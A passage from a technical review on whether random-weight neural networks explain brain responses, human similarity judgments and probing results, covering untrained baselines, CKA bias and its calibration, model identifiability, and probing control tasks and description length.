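A regression avoids the problem because it fits a constant for each voxel that absorbs the voxel's average response. With ridge regression, the trained network predicted V1 better than the random network in both datasets, including in all eight people in NSD. Its average correlation there was 0.395, compared with 0.342 for the random network, when the readout received each feature on a four-by-four grid of image regions. If chance is treated as zero, the random network reached 87 percent of the trained network's score.

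In the ridge results for NSD, training added 0.053 at V1 and 0.022 in a later, object-responsive region, which doesn't support a simple rule that training matters only in later areas. But the network was small and was trained on only 8,000 tiny images, so it may have learned little that would help in a later area.

### Brightness and contrast

Low-level image properties could explain much of the random networks' success in early visual areas. In the August study, Leutenegger represented each photograph by a single number, its average brightness. This representation scored 0.054 against V1, about the same as the random network's 0.053.

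The November study included a somewhat richer baseline, which measured brightness and local contrast in each region of the image. It used 32 numbers per photograph on a four-by-four grid, while the networks supplied 512. It predicted V1 in NSD with a correlation of 0.417, higher than either network, but did worse than both in the object-responsive region.

This baseline resembles the one that Hadidi and colleagues built from sentence position and word rate. But sentence position may be incidental to how the brain processes language, whereas responding to contrast is a large part of what V1 does. A network that predicts V1 from contrast has therefore matched something real about the area, though nothing that requires learning or that most people would call a concept.

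Local contrast could also explain the results for wide convolutional networks. Shuffling the pixels lowered those networks' scores, which rules out explanations based only on the overall distribution of pixel values. But shuffling would also lower the scores if the networks relied on local contrast, because a filter that covers scattered pixels can't measure contrast within a patch. Researchers could test this explanation by checking whether a wide random network improves predictions when they add it to a regression on brightness and contrast. Leutenegger tried this with the small network on the 720 photographs and found no improvement for either the trained or the random version. That test is inconclusive because the combined regression sometimes did worse than the baseline alone, even when Leutenegger gave the two sets of features separate penalties.

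The random network beat the baseline in the object-responsive region, so random convolution provides more than brightness and contrast on a coarse grid. It may also provide information about edges, textures and rough outlines, all of which random filters can register.

### Evidence that training matters

*Revealing Vision-Language Integration in the Brain with Multimodal Networks* (2024) found that trained vision and language models systematically outperformed the same models with random weights at predicting activity recorded inside the skull. The recordings came from electrodes at 1,090 sites in seven epilepsy patients, aged 4 to 19, who each watched a feature-length film. The researchers extracted features from trained and random versions of 14 vision, language and combined networks, then used ridge regression to predict activity around scene cuts and word onsets.

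The design avoids some problems in the language studies. The researchers used contiguous splits of each film. They also compared each network with a random version of the same architecture, which Kazemian and colleagues did not do in their comparison with AlexNet. But the electrodes covered many brain regions and the films included dialogue, so the overall result doesn't show how much training matters at each stage of the visual pathway.

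In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) trained eight versions of DINOv3, a vision transformer from Meta that learns from unlabeled images. They separately varied the model's size, the amount of training and the kind of image it learned from. They compared the versions with NSD and with magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings from four people viewing photographs of objects. MEG records the magnetic fields of brain activity many times a second.

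The largest model's predictions correlated with fMRI responses at 0.03 before training and 0.09 after, averaged across voxels. Treating chance as zero, the untrained model reached about a third of the trained model's score, far below the 87 percent for the small convolutional network at V1. The two figures are not directly comparable, because this average includes regions well beyond V1. But a lower share also makes sense for a transformer, whose architecture builds in fewer assumptions about how images are organized, and ScienceBlog reports that untrained transformers remained much weaker than convolutional networks at every width.

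Size made a smaller difference than training. Among fully trained models, the average correlation rose from 0.096 for the smallest model (21 million parameters) to 0.107 for one with 1.1 billion. The gain was mainly in higher-level regions. Raugel and colleagues varied no aspect of architecture except size, so their results can't show what replacing the transformer with a convolutional network would do.

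To test the effect of image type, they trained three copies of one architecture on 10 million images each, using ordinary photographs for one, satellite images for another and microscope images of cells for the third. They report that image type affected all their measures of similarity to the brain, and that the largest models trained on the largest number of ordinary photographs scored highest. Architecture cannot explain the difference between image types, since the three copies differ only in their training images.

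Raugel and colleagues also found that the match to early visual areas developed before the match to later ones. For each region, they measured when in training the score reached half its final value. This point came later in regions farther from V1 (r = 0.91), and the slowest regions included parts of the prefrontal cortex. They interpret this to mean that the model learns simple sensory representations first and needs much more data to learn the rest.

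Some of this ordering might come from random weights, though, because the measure starts from zero rather than from the untrained score. For the average voxel, half the final score is 0.045, which is only a quarter of the way from the untrained score of 0.03 to the final score of 0.09. A region that the untrained network already predicts fairly well needs less improvement to reach its halfway point, so it will get there sooner even if training improves every region at the same rate. Measuring when each region reaches half of its gain from training would avoid this problem. The MEG results are ambiguous in the same way, because the match to the brain's early responses also developed first.

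The comparison also depends on the choice of trained network. Parthasarathy, Hénaff and Simoncelli (2024) note in *Layerwise complexity-matched learning yields an improved model of cortical area V2* that networks trained end to end to recognize objects describe late visual areas well but early ones poorly. They instead give each stage of the network its own learning objective, suited to the complexity of what that stage can compute. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) extends this approach to video and finds that it outperforms end-to-end supervised training in all three cortical areas tested. A tie between a random network and an ordinary object classifier at V1 therefore doesn't show that V1's responses owe little to learning, because the classifier's training may have been poorly suited to modeling V1.

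### Architecture as a stand-in for evolution

One way to explain a good untrained score is to compare architecture to what evolution has built into the brain, and training to an individual's experience. Schrimpf and colleagues suggested this for language. The comparison is more concrete in vision, because newborn animals' visual systems already have a good deal of structure. Bonner argues that if training on massive data were the crucial factor, changes to architecture alone could never produce a brain-like system. In this view, starting with the right architecture might make later learning much faster.

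The fruit fly's visual system is an example of inherited wiring. *Neuronal parts list and wiring diagram for a visual system* describes the fly's optic lobe as about as literal a convolutional network as biology could offer. The same cell types repeat in columns across a regular hexagonal grid, much as a convolutional network applies the same filter across an image. Flies raised in darkness show no detected changes in the structure or function of the neurons that carry visual signals onward, and only subtle changes in visual behavior. The system can apparently develop without visual experience, though spontaneous activity before the fly emerges might still play a role.

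It is less clear that primates inherit the same thing. A convolutional network uses identical weights at every position, while each part of the primate cortex has its own connections. xcorr's *Is early vision like a convolutional neural net?* (2021), a neuroscience blog post, calls weight sharing a crude approximation of how the visual cortex is organized, and raises the possibility that the brain needs visual input to achieve something similar. If so, an untrained convolutional network starts with a property that a young primate partly has to learn, and the network's score would overstate what evolution supplies.

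*Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment* (2025) used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies a set of designs and keeps the most successful, to find convolutional architectures that match the brain. With random weights, the selected networks matched the brain better than trained image classifiers did, whether the match was measured by regression or by RSA.

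This shows that an architecture can do much more than researchers usually use it for. But the algorithm selected architectures by how well they matched brain data, so brain data shaped the result even though no one adjusted the weights. Natural selection, by contrast, favored animals that survived and reproduced, regardless of whether they resembled a modern fMRI recording. The search is better described as a different way of fitting a model to the brain than as evidence that a model can match the brain well without fitting.

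Ordinary convolutional networks have a milder version of the same problem. Their design was inspired by wiring diagrams of the visual cortex from the 1960s, and engineers then spent decades keeping the variants that worked on natural images. Even an untrained convolutional network therefore reflects much that its designers learned, partly from the brain.

### From a good score to a concept

Even if architecture accounts for most of a network's brain score, including in IT, the brain's concepts may still depend heavily on learning. In some comparisons, the best untrained convolutional network built by Kazemian and colleagues predicted visual cortex nearly as well as trained AlexNet. They then trained a linear classifier on the untrained network's features to sort photographs by type of scene. ScienceBlog reports that it did far worse than the same kind of classifier on trained AlexNet's features.

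These results are compatible because a brain score reflects all the variation in responses, whatever its source. In a hypothetical voxel, 80 percent of the variation might depend on an object's size and outline, and the other 20 percent on whether the object is an animal. If these properties are unrelated, a network that captures size and outline perfectly but has no information about whether the object is an animal will predict the voxel's responses with a correlation of √0.8, or about 0.89. A researcher who saw only that score might conclude that the network had nearly all the information in the voxel, even though it lacked the part that matters to someone studying concepts, which is whether the object is an animal.

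The inference also confuses two meanings of "learning". Testing a network with random weights shows what it can do without adjusting its connections, but not how an infant's brain comes to group dogs with other dogs, which could depend on inherited wiring, experience or both. Even if an untrained network matched the measured responses perfectly, that would show only that one way of producing them doesn't require training. To find out whether people need experience to form a concept, researchers would have to study people with different experience, or animals whose visual experience they can control, as in the work on flies raised in darkness.

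Claims about AI models can be tested more directly, because researchers can compare the same architecture before and after training. They can also examine the parts of the brain response that still differ between categories after accounting for brightness, contrast and outline. If a trained network predicted those parts much better than its untrained version did, that would be better evidence that it had learned visual categories than a high average score across the inferior temporal (IT) cortex.

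## Matching human similarity judgments

Human similarity judgments test whether a model has learned humanlike concepts more directly than voxel responses do, because people tend to judge similarity by what kind of thing an object is. A model can predict a voxel's response well from contrast or sentence length, which few people would call concepts.

The largest collection of such judgments uses THINGS, a database of photographs of 1,854 objects. In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three of the objects, such as the suit, flamingo and car in *VICE* (2022), and picks the one least like the other two, which marks those two as the most similar pair. Participants don't have to agree on the meaning of a rating scale, and the third object gives them a context for comparing the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) gives the example of a tomato and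 milk, which people might pair if the third object is a table, since both are food, but perhaps not if the third object is wine.

### From choices to dimensions

The 1,854 objects form about 1.06 billion possible triplets, and researchers have collected judgments on roughly 4.7 million, so each pair of objects appears in only about eight trials. The simplest measure of a pair's similarity is the share of its trials in which people picked the third object as the odd one out, but eight trials are too few for a reliable estimate. Researchers have collected judgments on every possible triplet only for small subsets, such as one of 48 objects.

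For the full set they fit a model called Sparse Positive Similarity Embedding (SPoSE). It gives each object i a vector xᵢ of numbers that cannot be negative. When the three objects are i, j and k, the model's probability that a person leaves i and j together is

exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) / [exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ·xₖ) + exp(xⱼ·xₖ)].

The fitting procedure adjusts the vectors to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, with a penalty that pushes most entries to zero. The products xᵢ·xⱼ then give a similarity for every pair, including pairs that few people judged.

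Suppose there are two dimensions, food and drink, and the vectors are (1.5, 0) for the tomato, (1, 1.5) for milk, (0.5, 1.5) for wine and (0, 0) for the table. With the table as the third object, the model pairs the tomato and milk with a probability of 69 percent. If wine replaces the table, that probability falls to 20 percent, and the probability of pairing milk and wine is 70 percent.

People can usually name what a dimension stands for, because each object has few nonzero entries and none can cancel another. Human judgments give 66 dimensions, with labels such as "food-related", "animal-related" and "red". These dimensions predict 64.1 percent of held-out choices, close to the noise ceiling of about 67 percent.

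### ChatGPT and Gemini as participants

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave the same 4.7 million triplets to two AI models. Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received the photographs. ChatGPT-3.5 could not take images, so it received each object's name and a short definition. The researchers fitted SPoSE to each model's answers and kept 66 dimensions to match the human set.

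| Measure | ChatGPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own held-out choices predicted | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| Noise ceiling for those choices | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |
| Objects assigned to the right category | 83.4% | 78.3% | 87.1% |
| Dimensions that correlate above 0.4 with a human one | 31 of 66 | 42 of 66 | – |

The first two rows show how well a system's 66 dimensions predict that same system's choices, so they measure consistency, not agreement with people. The category test bears more directly on whether models learn humanlike concepts. It assigned each object to whichever of 18 categories had the nearest average vector, and chance accuracy was about 10 percent.

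People had dimensions for particular colors, such as red, white and black, that neither model had. Reaching 95 to 99 percent of the full embedding's performance took 7 to 13 dimensions per object for people and 3 to 8 for ChatGPT.

Du and colleagues included a control called a random representation. They assigned each object a vector of 1,000 random numbers, derived 4.7 million choices from the distances between the vectors, and fitted SPoSE to those choices. The resulting dimensions made no sense to human readers. This is good evidence that SPoSE does not produce interpretable dimensions from random data, but the control isn't an untrained network baseline, because the random vectors contain no information about the objects.

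The photographs also had an input-only baseline, a fixed set of Gabor filters, which respond to stripes of a given width and orientation. ChatGPT and Gemini both matched human judgments better than the filters did. ChatGPT's text input had no such baseline. A program that counts the words two definitions share might also sort many objects into the right category, so without its score, it is hard to know how impressive 83.4 percent is.

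An untrained chatbot could not take the test the way ChatGPT did, because its answers would be gibberish. But Du and colleagues also derived choices from the internal features of open models, by pairing the two objects with the most similar features. The same procedure could be run on a model with random weights.

The correlation with human judgments depends on whether researchers build the model's similarity table from its answers or from its features. On the 48 objects, the table from the answers of Qwen2-VL, an open vision-language model, correlated at 0.70 with the human table. The table from its features, taken only from the part of the model that processes images, correlated at 0.42. For Llama 3.1, the figures were 0.51 and 0.49. An untrained score from features is therefore a fair comparison only for a trained score from features.

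To compare the dimensions with brain activity, Du and colleagues used the Natural Scenes Dataset, whose photographs neither the people nor the models had judged. They therefore estimated each photograph's values on the 66 dimensions by regression from the features of CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions. ChatGPT's dimensions reached about 90 percent of the human dimensions' performance at predicting voxel responses. Since both sets of values were estimated from CLIP's features, some of that similarity in performance may come from CLIP.

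### What moves the score in trained networks

Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues compared a wide range of trained vision networks on the THINGS judgments in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (2022). For each set of three photographs, they found the pair whose representations in the network had the highest cosine similarity, then counted how often people had chosen the remaining photograph as the odd one out.

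Across models, accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs correlated at only 0.099 with agreement with people, and the number of parameters made no difference. The training objective, the quantity that training tries to improve, mattered much more. ResNet-50 networks trained with different objectives scored quite differently, while different architectures trained with the same objective scored about the same. Networks trained on captioned images or on larger and more varied datasets did best. The results were similar on two other datasets, in which people arranged pictures on a screen by similarity.

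This result may be compatible with the brain-score studies, in which architecture made a large difference, because those differences were largest among untrained networks and Muttenthaler and colleagues compared trained ones. If training makes networks with different architectures more alike, architecture could largely determine a network's score before training and matter little afterwards. Muttenthaler and colleagues also compared a fairly narrow range of architectures, since all were good enough at image recognition for someone to have trained and released them.

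The ResNet-50 result is evidence for a learning claim because the models compared had the same architecture and differed only in their learned weights. But it can't show how much training adds over random weights, because the study's main comparisons include no random-weight score on the THINGS judgments. The main comparisons by Du and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues also lack one.

### Random weights on other judgments

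Researchers have tested untrained networks on simpler judgments. In one common test, people see a picture and two distorted versions of it and say which version is closer to the original. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018) found that trained networks predicted these answers well and that a randomly initialized network did much worse. *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?* (2022) ran the test on many ImageNet networks, and an untrained one again came last. AlexNet, one of the oldest, did best. Beyond a moderate level of ImageNet accuracy, more accurate classifiers were worse at predicting people's answers. VGG, another older network, scored 67.0. Guessing would score 50, and disagreement among people limits the highest possible score to 73.9.

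*Seeing Eye to AI?* (2025) compared networks with human judgments of how similar the marks used in charts are. With random weights, most architectures matched the human judgments about as well as the mean squared difference between pixels did. Theory predicts this result because random layers largely preserve the ranking of similarities in their input. AlexNet and SqueezeNet were exceptions in most of the tasks, and AlexNet always scored highest among the random networks, so architecture can improve on pixel comparison even without training.

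Neither kind of judgment requires knowing what an object is. On THINGS, an untrained vision network should fall further behind a trained one, because the pixels of a photograph are only weakly related to whether it shows a tool or a toy. It would probably still beat the 33.3 percent expected by chance, because several of the human dimensions are colors, shapes or textures, and random filters respond to all of these to some extent.

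### Shared features of the stimuli

Two systems can get a high similarity score because both respond to the same incidental feature, such as color or texture. For example, if photographs of food tend to have white backgrounds and photographs of animals tend to have green ones, a network that responds only to the background will appear to group foods together.

The size of the effect is easy to work out. Make a third table that holds the difference in background color for every pair of photographs. If it correlates at 0.5 with the network's table and at 0.4 with the human one, and the two have nothing else in common, they will still correlate at 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. If the observed correlation is 0.30, the partial correlation, which removes the linear effect of background, is

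(0.30 − 0.20) / √[(1 − 0.5²)(1 − 0.4²)] = 0.13.

Partial correlation controls only for the features that researchers measure. It can also remove too much. When background and category are correlated, controlling for background may also remove some of the similarity that comes from the concept itself. Only photographs that break this correlation, such as food on grass, can separate the two.

### When unrelated representations look similar

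CKA has a more basic problem. In a 2025 study of Pythia models, AlKhamissi and colleagues compared trained models reading the sentences people had read, the same models reading random token sequences of the same length, and untrained models reading the real sentences. CKA gave real and random text similar scores and ranked the untrained models above the trained ones. Regression separated real from random text most clearly, and RSA did so less clearly. The researchers therefore rejected CKA and RSA as measures of brain alignment on current language datasets.

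One likely contributor is CKA's upward bias with many activations and few stimuli, which a short calculation for pure noise makes precise. Let X and Y each hold d independent random activations for n stimuli, with mean 0 and variance 1. Every entry of XᵀY is a sum of n unrelated products. It averages zero, but its square averages n, so the d² entries add up to about nd² in the numerator of CKA. In the denominator, XᵀX has d diagonal entries close to n and about d² others whose squares average n, which makes ‖XᵀX‖² about dn² + d²n. The same holds for Y, so

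CKA ≈ nd² / (dn² + d²n) = d / (n + d).

With 1,000 stimuli, two sets of pure noise have a CKA of about 0.09 if each has 100 activations per stimulus, 0.50 if each has 1,000 and 0.80 if each has 4,000. Activations in real networks are correlated, so they behave like a smaller number of independent ones, but the bias still makes wider models look more alike.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) analyzes this bias and a second one that comes from model depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score. Comparing more pairs raises the highest score expected by chance. In simulations with pure noise, the maximum CKA was higher for models with 128 layers than for models with two.

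To correct the score, the researchers shuffle which stimulus in one model is paired with which stimulus in the other, then repeat the entire analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers. They apply the same shuffle to every layer of a model, which preserves the relations between its layers. After a few hundred shuffles, they set a threshold τ at the score that only 5 percent of shuffled results exceed. If the observed score s is above τ, the calibrated score is (s − τ)/(1 − τ). Otherwise it is zero. For example, with a threshold of 0.50, a CKA of 0.60 becomes 0.20.

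### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a well-known claim that Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to the hypothesis, neural networks' representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality as the networks grow more capable, even when one network learns from images and another from text. If so, finding the same structure in people would be less surprising.

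The reanalysis used 1,024 images with matching text and 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model. Before calibration, CKA between the paired models rose with the language model's capability, with a correlation of 0.86. After calibration, the correlation was 0.45. For Procrustes distance, which measures how well one set of points can be rotated onto another, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39.

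Mutual k-nearest neighbors, a measure of shared neighbors, still had a correlation of about 0.85 with capability after calibration. For each stimulus, it finds the ten closest stimuli in each model and counts how many are on both lists. Unrelated models would share about 1 percent of these neighbors (10 in 1,023), however wide the models are. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which things are near each other, but not on how far apart they are, and they call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) has since adopted the same calibration, with 500 shuffles for each pair of models.

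The paper's phrase for the global trend, "largely disappears", may be a little strong for a correlation of 0.45. The more important limit for claims about learning is that shuffling tests only whether any relationship exists. Two untrained networks that receive the same photographs would pass easily, because both preserve similarities among the photographs. This explanation is less likely when images are compared with text, because pixels and words have little in common for random weights to preserve. When researchers compare a network with people who judged the same images, they need the untrained network as well as the shuffle.

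### Can the right model win?

The odd-one-out score avoids the problem with width. If a network's similarities were unrelated to people's, it would agree with them a third of the time whether it had 100 activations or 10,000. But researchers often improve the score by multiplying the network's activations by a matrix W. They fit W so that the resulting similarities predict human choices, then test the fitted similarities on new images. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that this raised accuracy substantially, to between 60 and 61.5 percent for the networks trained on captioned images or the largest photograph collection.

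Fitting a matrix to human judgments makes different networks harder to tell apart. Take three objects described by size and by whether they are alive: a mouse (−1, 1), an elephant (1, 1) and a truck (1, −1). Before fitting, network A triples the size number, so the elephant and truck are the closest pair and the mouse is the odd one out. Network B triples the other number instead, which makes the truck the odd one out. A matrix that divides A's first number by three and triples its second turns A into B exactly, so after fitting they make the same predictions. If people usually pick the truck, fitting raises A's score to match B's, even though only B predicted that choice before fitting.

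Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested whether predictive accuracy identifies the model that produced a set of similarity judgments. They fitted 20 trained vision models to 4.5 million THINGS judgments and used each fitted model in turn as an artificial participant, adding enough randomness to its choices to match human inconsistency. Then they fitted all 20 models from scratch to the artificial choices. If accuracy does identify the right model, the one that produced the choices should predict them best.

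With a few thousand triplets, the model that had produced the data won less than 20 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent by guessing. With 100,000 it won less than half the time, and even with 4.2 million it won less than 80 percent. The errors were systematic, with a version of CLIP built on ResNet-50 repeatedly winning on data that other models had produced. Limiting every model to 500 features did not help, so the number of adjustable weights was not the main cause. Models were harder to identify if their similarities had changed most during the original fitting or if their fitted representations varied along many dimensions.

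Less fitting made the models easier to identify but lowered their accuracy on the human data. With the full matrix, several models came close to the noise ceiling on the real judgments, and none was significantly better than all the others. Choosing an analysis for accuracy alone would therefore mean choosing the one that was worst at telling models apart.

All 20 models were trained, so the study doesn't show how often an untrained network would be mistaken for a trained one. Fitting would probably raise an untrained network's score too, because W can amplify any useful information in its random features. Reporting the training increment with and without fitting would show how much of the apparent similarity existed before the features were fitted to human data. Avitan and Golan also point out that in a real experiment the true model, the human mind, is not among the candidates, so recovering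 the right model in simulation is only a minimum requirement.

### Matching the pattern as well as the score

*Only Brains Align with Brains* (ICLR 2026) proposes a stricter criterion for brain data. A model that matches one visual region should also show that region's pattern of similarity to the other regions. V4's activity, for example, might be very similar to V2's, somewhat less similar to V1's and only weakly similar to that of a face-selective region.

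The researchers tested many different vision models on fMRI recordings of people watching short videos. Many of the models predicted the recordings about equally well, with differences no larger than the variation between people. The patterns across brain regions were highly stable from person to person, but even the top-ranked models failed to reproduce them. Models with nearly equal predictive scores also differed sharply on this test. The paper therefore distinguishes predicting brain activity, which may be enough for some applications, from being aligned with the brain.

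Muttenthaler and colleagues divided the THINGS triplets by the human dimension that best explained why two of the objects belonged together. Trained networks did well when the shared property was being food or an animal and worse when it was a connection with sport or royalty. The same breakdown for an untrained network would show whether its correct answers are mostly on triplets explained by color or shape. Overall accuracy cannot show this, even when it is above the 33.3 percent expected by chance.

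## Probes for linguistic and world knowledge

Researchers can probe a network for almost any concept they can label, but they found early on that random networks also do well on these tests. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers studying language networks developed most of the baselines that probing studies use today.

### Untrained sentence encoders

*What you can cram into a single vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) presents ten tests of the information in a sentence encoder, a network that turns a whole sentence into one vector. Each test uses a probe trained on 100,000 sentences and scored on 10,000 others. Some tests cover the surface of the sentence, such as which of 1,000 words it contains. Others cover grammar, or whether the sentence has been altered by swapping two neighboring words, reversing the order of two clauses, or replacing a noun or verb.

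The researchers trained three encoder architectures on tasks such as translation and compared them with untrained versions. All the encoders received trained fastText word vectors as input, so the untrained versions used embedding-preserving randomization. The table shows accuracy in percent for their best recurrent encoder, which reads the sentence in both directions and keeps the largest value each unit reaches.

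| Test | Chance | Average of word vectors | Untrained encoder | Encoder trained on translation | Untrained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense of main verb | 50.0 | 89.1 | 89.2 | 89.5 | 99% |
| Singular or plural subject | 50.0 | 82.1 | 85.8 | 90.3 | 89% |
| Depth of grammatical tree | 17.9 | 37.1 | 46.2 | 51.7 | 84% |
| Swapped neighbors | 50.0 | 50.8 | 70.6 | 73.7 | 87% |
| Reversed clauses | 50.0 | 54.8 | 68.3 | 75.4 | 72% |
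| Replaced word | 50.0 | 54.2 | 73.3 | 73.2 | 100% |
| Which word it contains | 0.5 | 91.6 | 88.8 | 58.3 | 153% |

The tense result occurs because, in 95.2 percent of the test sentences, the main verb has the same tense as most of the other verbs, so a probe can succeed without finding the main verb. Even an average of the word vectors, with no encoder, does as well as the trained encoder.

The results of the replaced-word test are harder to explain. Averaging the word vectors barely beats chance, but the untrained encoder matches the trained one. Conneau and colleagues suspect something in the architecture helps. Among sentences that people had also judged, the untrained encoder marked 83 percent as altered, although only about half were. The researchers could see no clear reason for its mistakes.

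The share in the last row is above 100 percent because training on translation made individual words harder to recover. The shares also depend on the architecture. For a convolutional encoder, the untrained share on tree depth was only 46 percent. *No Training Required* (2019) later ran random encoders on the same tests and found them most competitive on the tests that mainly require noticing certain words.

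### The size of the probe's training set

In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) used untrained networks whose word vectors were also random. They probed LSTMs for 45 parts of speech and for 1,327 "supertags", finer labels that describe how a word combines with its neighbors. They repeated the analysis with 10% and 1% of the probe's training sentences.

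| Task and probe training data | Untrained LSTM | Trained language model | Each word's most frequent tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, all | 93.8 | 96.9 | 89.9 |
| Parts of speech, 10% | 90.6 | 96.1 | 88.6 |
| Parts of speech, 1% | 74.5 | 94.8 | 81.8 |
| Supertags, all | 85.4 | 93.1 | 71.6 |
| Supertags, 10% | 77.0 | 90.1 | 68.3 |
| Supertags, 1% | 62.0 | 83.9 | 62.3 |

(The untrained scores are for the first layer and the better of two random draws.)

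The training increment for parts of speech rises from 3.1 points to 20.3, although neither network has changed. A paper that reports an increment therefore needs to state how much data the probe was trained on.

Zhang and Bowman suspected that a probe with plenty of data memorizes which tags go with which combinations of neighboring words. To test this, they trained probes to identify the word a few places before or after the current one. Probes on untrained LSTMs did better than probes on any trained model. Similarly, photographs have been found to be easier to reconstruct from random image networks than from trained ones. An untrained LSTM preserves more detail about the surrounding words, and a probe with enough examples can use that detail to predict tags. With a trained network, a probe needs far fewer examples to extract the grammatical information.

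Training the network does not always help, even when the probe has its full training set. LSTMs trained as autoencoders, which learn to reproduce their input, scored below the untrained LSTMs on both tasks.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Cutting the training data was one way to limit memorization. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring it directly. A control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same set as the real labels. For example, "dog" might always count as a verb, and "run" might always count as an adjective, whatever the sentence. The labels have no linguistic logic, so a probe can succeed only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label. Then

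selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A linear probe on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, scored 97.2 percent on parts of speech and 71.2 percent on random tags, for a selectivity of 26 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. Adding the hidden layer raised accuracy by 0.1 points on parts of speech and by 21.6 points on random tags, which the probe has to memorize.

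Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not reliably raise selectivity.

An untrained baseline replaces the trained network but keeps the labels, which shows how well a probe can predict them without the training. A control task replaces the labels instead, which shows how much the probe can memorize from the trained network's representations. The two methods can give very different results, as Hewitt and Liang found for the linear probe.

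| Representation | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layer on ELMo's trained word vectors | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

ELMo's second layer may encode more about parts of speech than its 0.3-point accuracy lead over the untrained layer suggests. Individual words are harder to recognize from the second layer, so a probe must reach about the same accuracy with less help from memorization. Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe relies on properties that emerged in training. The untrained layer still has a selectivity of 20.6 in the table, so high selectivity alone is not evidence of learning.

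*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on a control task comes only from the probe. If it did, the probe should do equally well with any representation. In Hewitt and Liang's results, the same linear probe's accuracy on random tags ranges from 65.2 to 75.7 percent across representations, so control accuracy reflects the representation as well as the probe.

Researchers still use control tasks and have adapted them to shortcuts other than word identity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a model's written-out reasoning would help the model when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could do well by recognizing a state's position. One control gave every state at a given position the same random label. Another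 shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat the shuffled control, so they detected more than position.

### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with a measure of how much effort a probe needs to predict the labels. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have a network's representations, but only Alice has the labels. The measure is the number of bits Alice must send for Bob to reconstruct them. If a probe assigns probability p to the correct label, sending that label takes log₂(1/p) bits, so better predictions make the message shorter.

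Bob also needs the probe. In the online code, Alice sends the labels in blocks, and after each block both of them train the same probe on everything sent so far. With K possible labels, the total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ),

where t₁ is the size of the first block and the sum runs over the later labels, each predicted by a probe trained only on earlier blocks.

Suppose there are 16 yes-or-no labels. If four examples are enough for the probe to give every later label a probability of 0.8, the message takes 4 + 12 × 0.32 = 7.9 bits. If the probe needs eight examples to reach that probability, the message takes 8 + 8 × 0.32 = 10.6 bits. The two probes are equally accurate in the end, but the second has a longer code because it needed more data. The measure therefore captures the effect that Zhang and Bowman found by shrinking the training set. An alternative, the variational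 code, includes the probe's weights in the message and uses more bits for weights that need greater precision.

Description length reveals memorization that accuracy does not. On word vectors from one layer of ELMo, a large probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3 percent) than on real parts of speech (93.7 percent). But the description length, measured with an online code, was 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the real ones. It was shorter for the real tags with all ten probe designs tested on this layer, whereas accuracy was higher for the real tags with only two.

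Voita and Titov also randomized ELMo's layers while keeping its trained word vectors. The trained layers gave shorter codes than the random ones. The next table gives the random layer's improvement over the word vectors as a percentage of the first trained layer's improvement.

| Task | By accuracy | By variational code | By online code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 68% | 77% | 62% |
| Grammatical dependencies | 72% | 71% | 68% |
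| Phrase types | 16% | 53% | 12% |
| Semantic roles (who did what to whom) | 31% | 57% | 9% |

For parts of speech and dependencies, random layers provide most of the improvement by every measure. For phrase types and semantic roles, they provide about half of it by one code and about a tenth by the other. Voita and Titov emphasize that their two codes agree. The codes do agree on which representations are better, but for phrase types and semantic roles they give different estimates of how much of the improvement requires training.

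### A hundred random networks

By 2020, researchers had good reasons to compare probes with random networks, but they usually used only one or two. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reran three kinds of probing experiment against 100 randomized networks each, enough to test for significance against random networks instead of random guessing. At the usual 5 percent level, a trained layer passes only if no more than four of the 100 random networks match or beat it.

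Two of the experiments used BERT with all its weights redrawn at random. In one, linear probes classified 1,000 sentences from the film site IMDb as positive or negative, using the average of each sentence's token representations. Probes on every layer of trained BERT clearly beat guessing, but none significantly beat those on the random networks. The later layers did show an upward trend.

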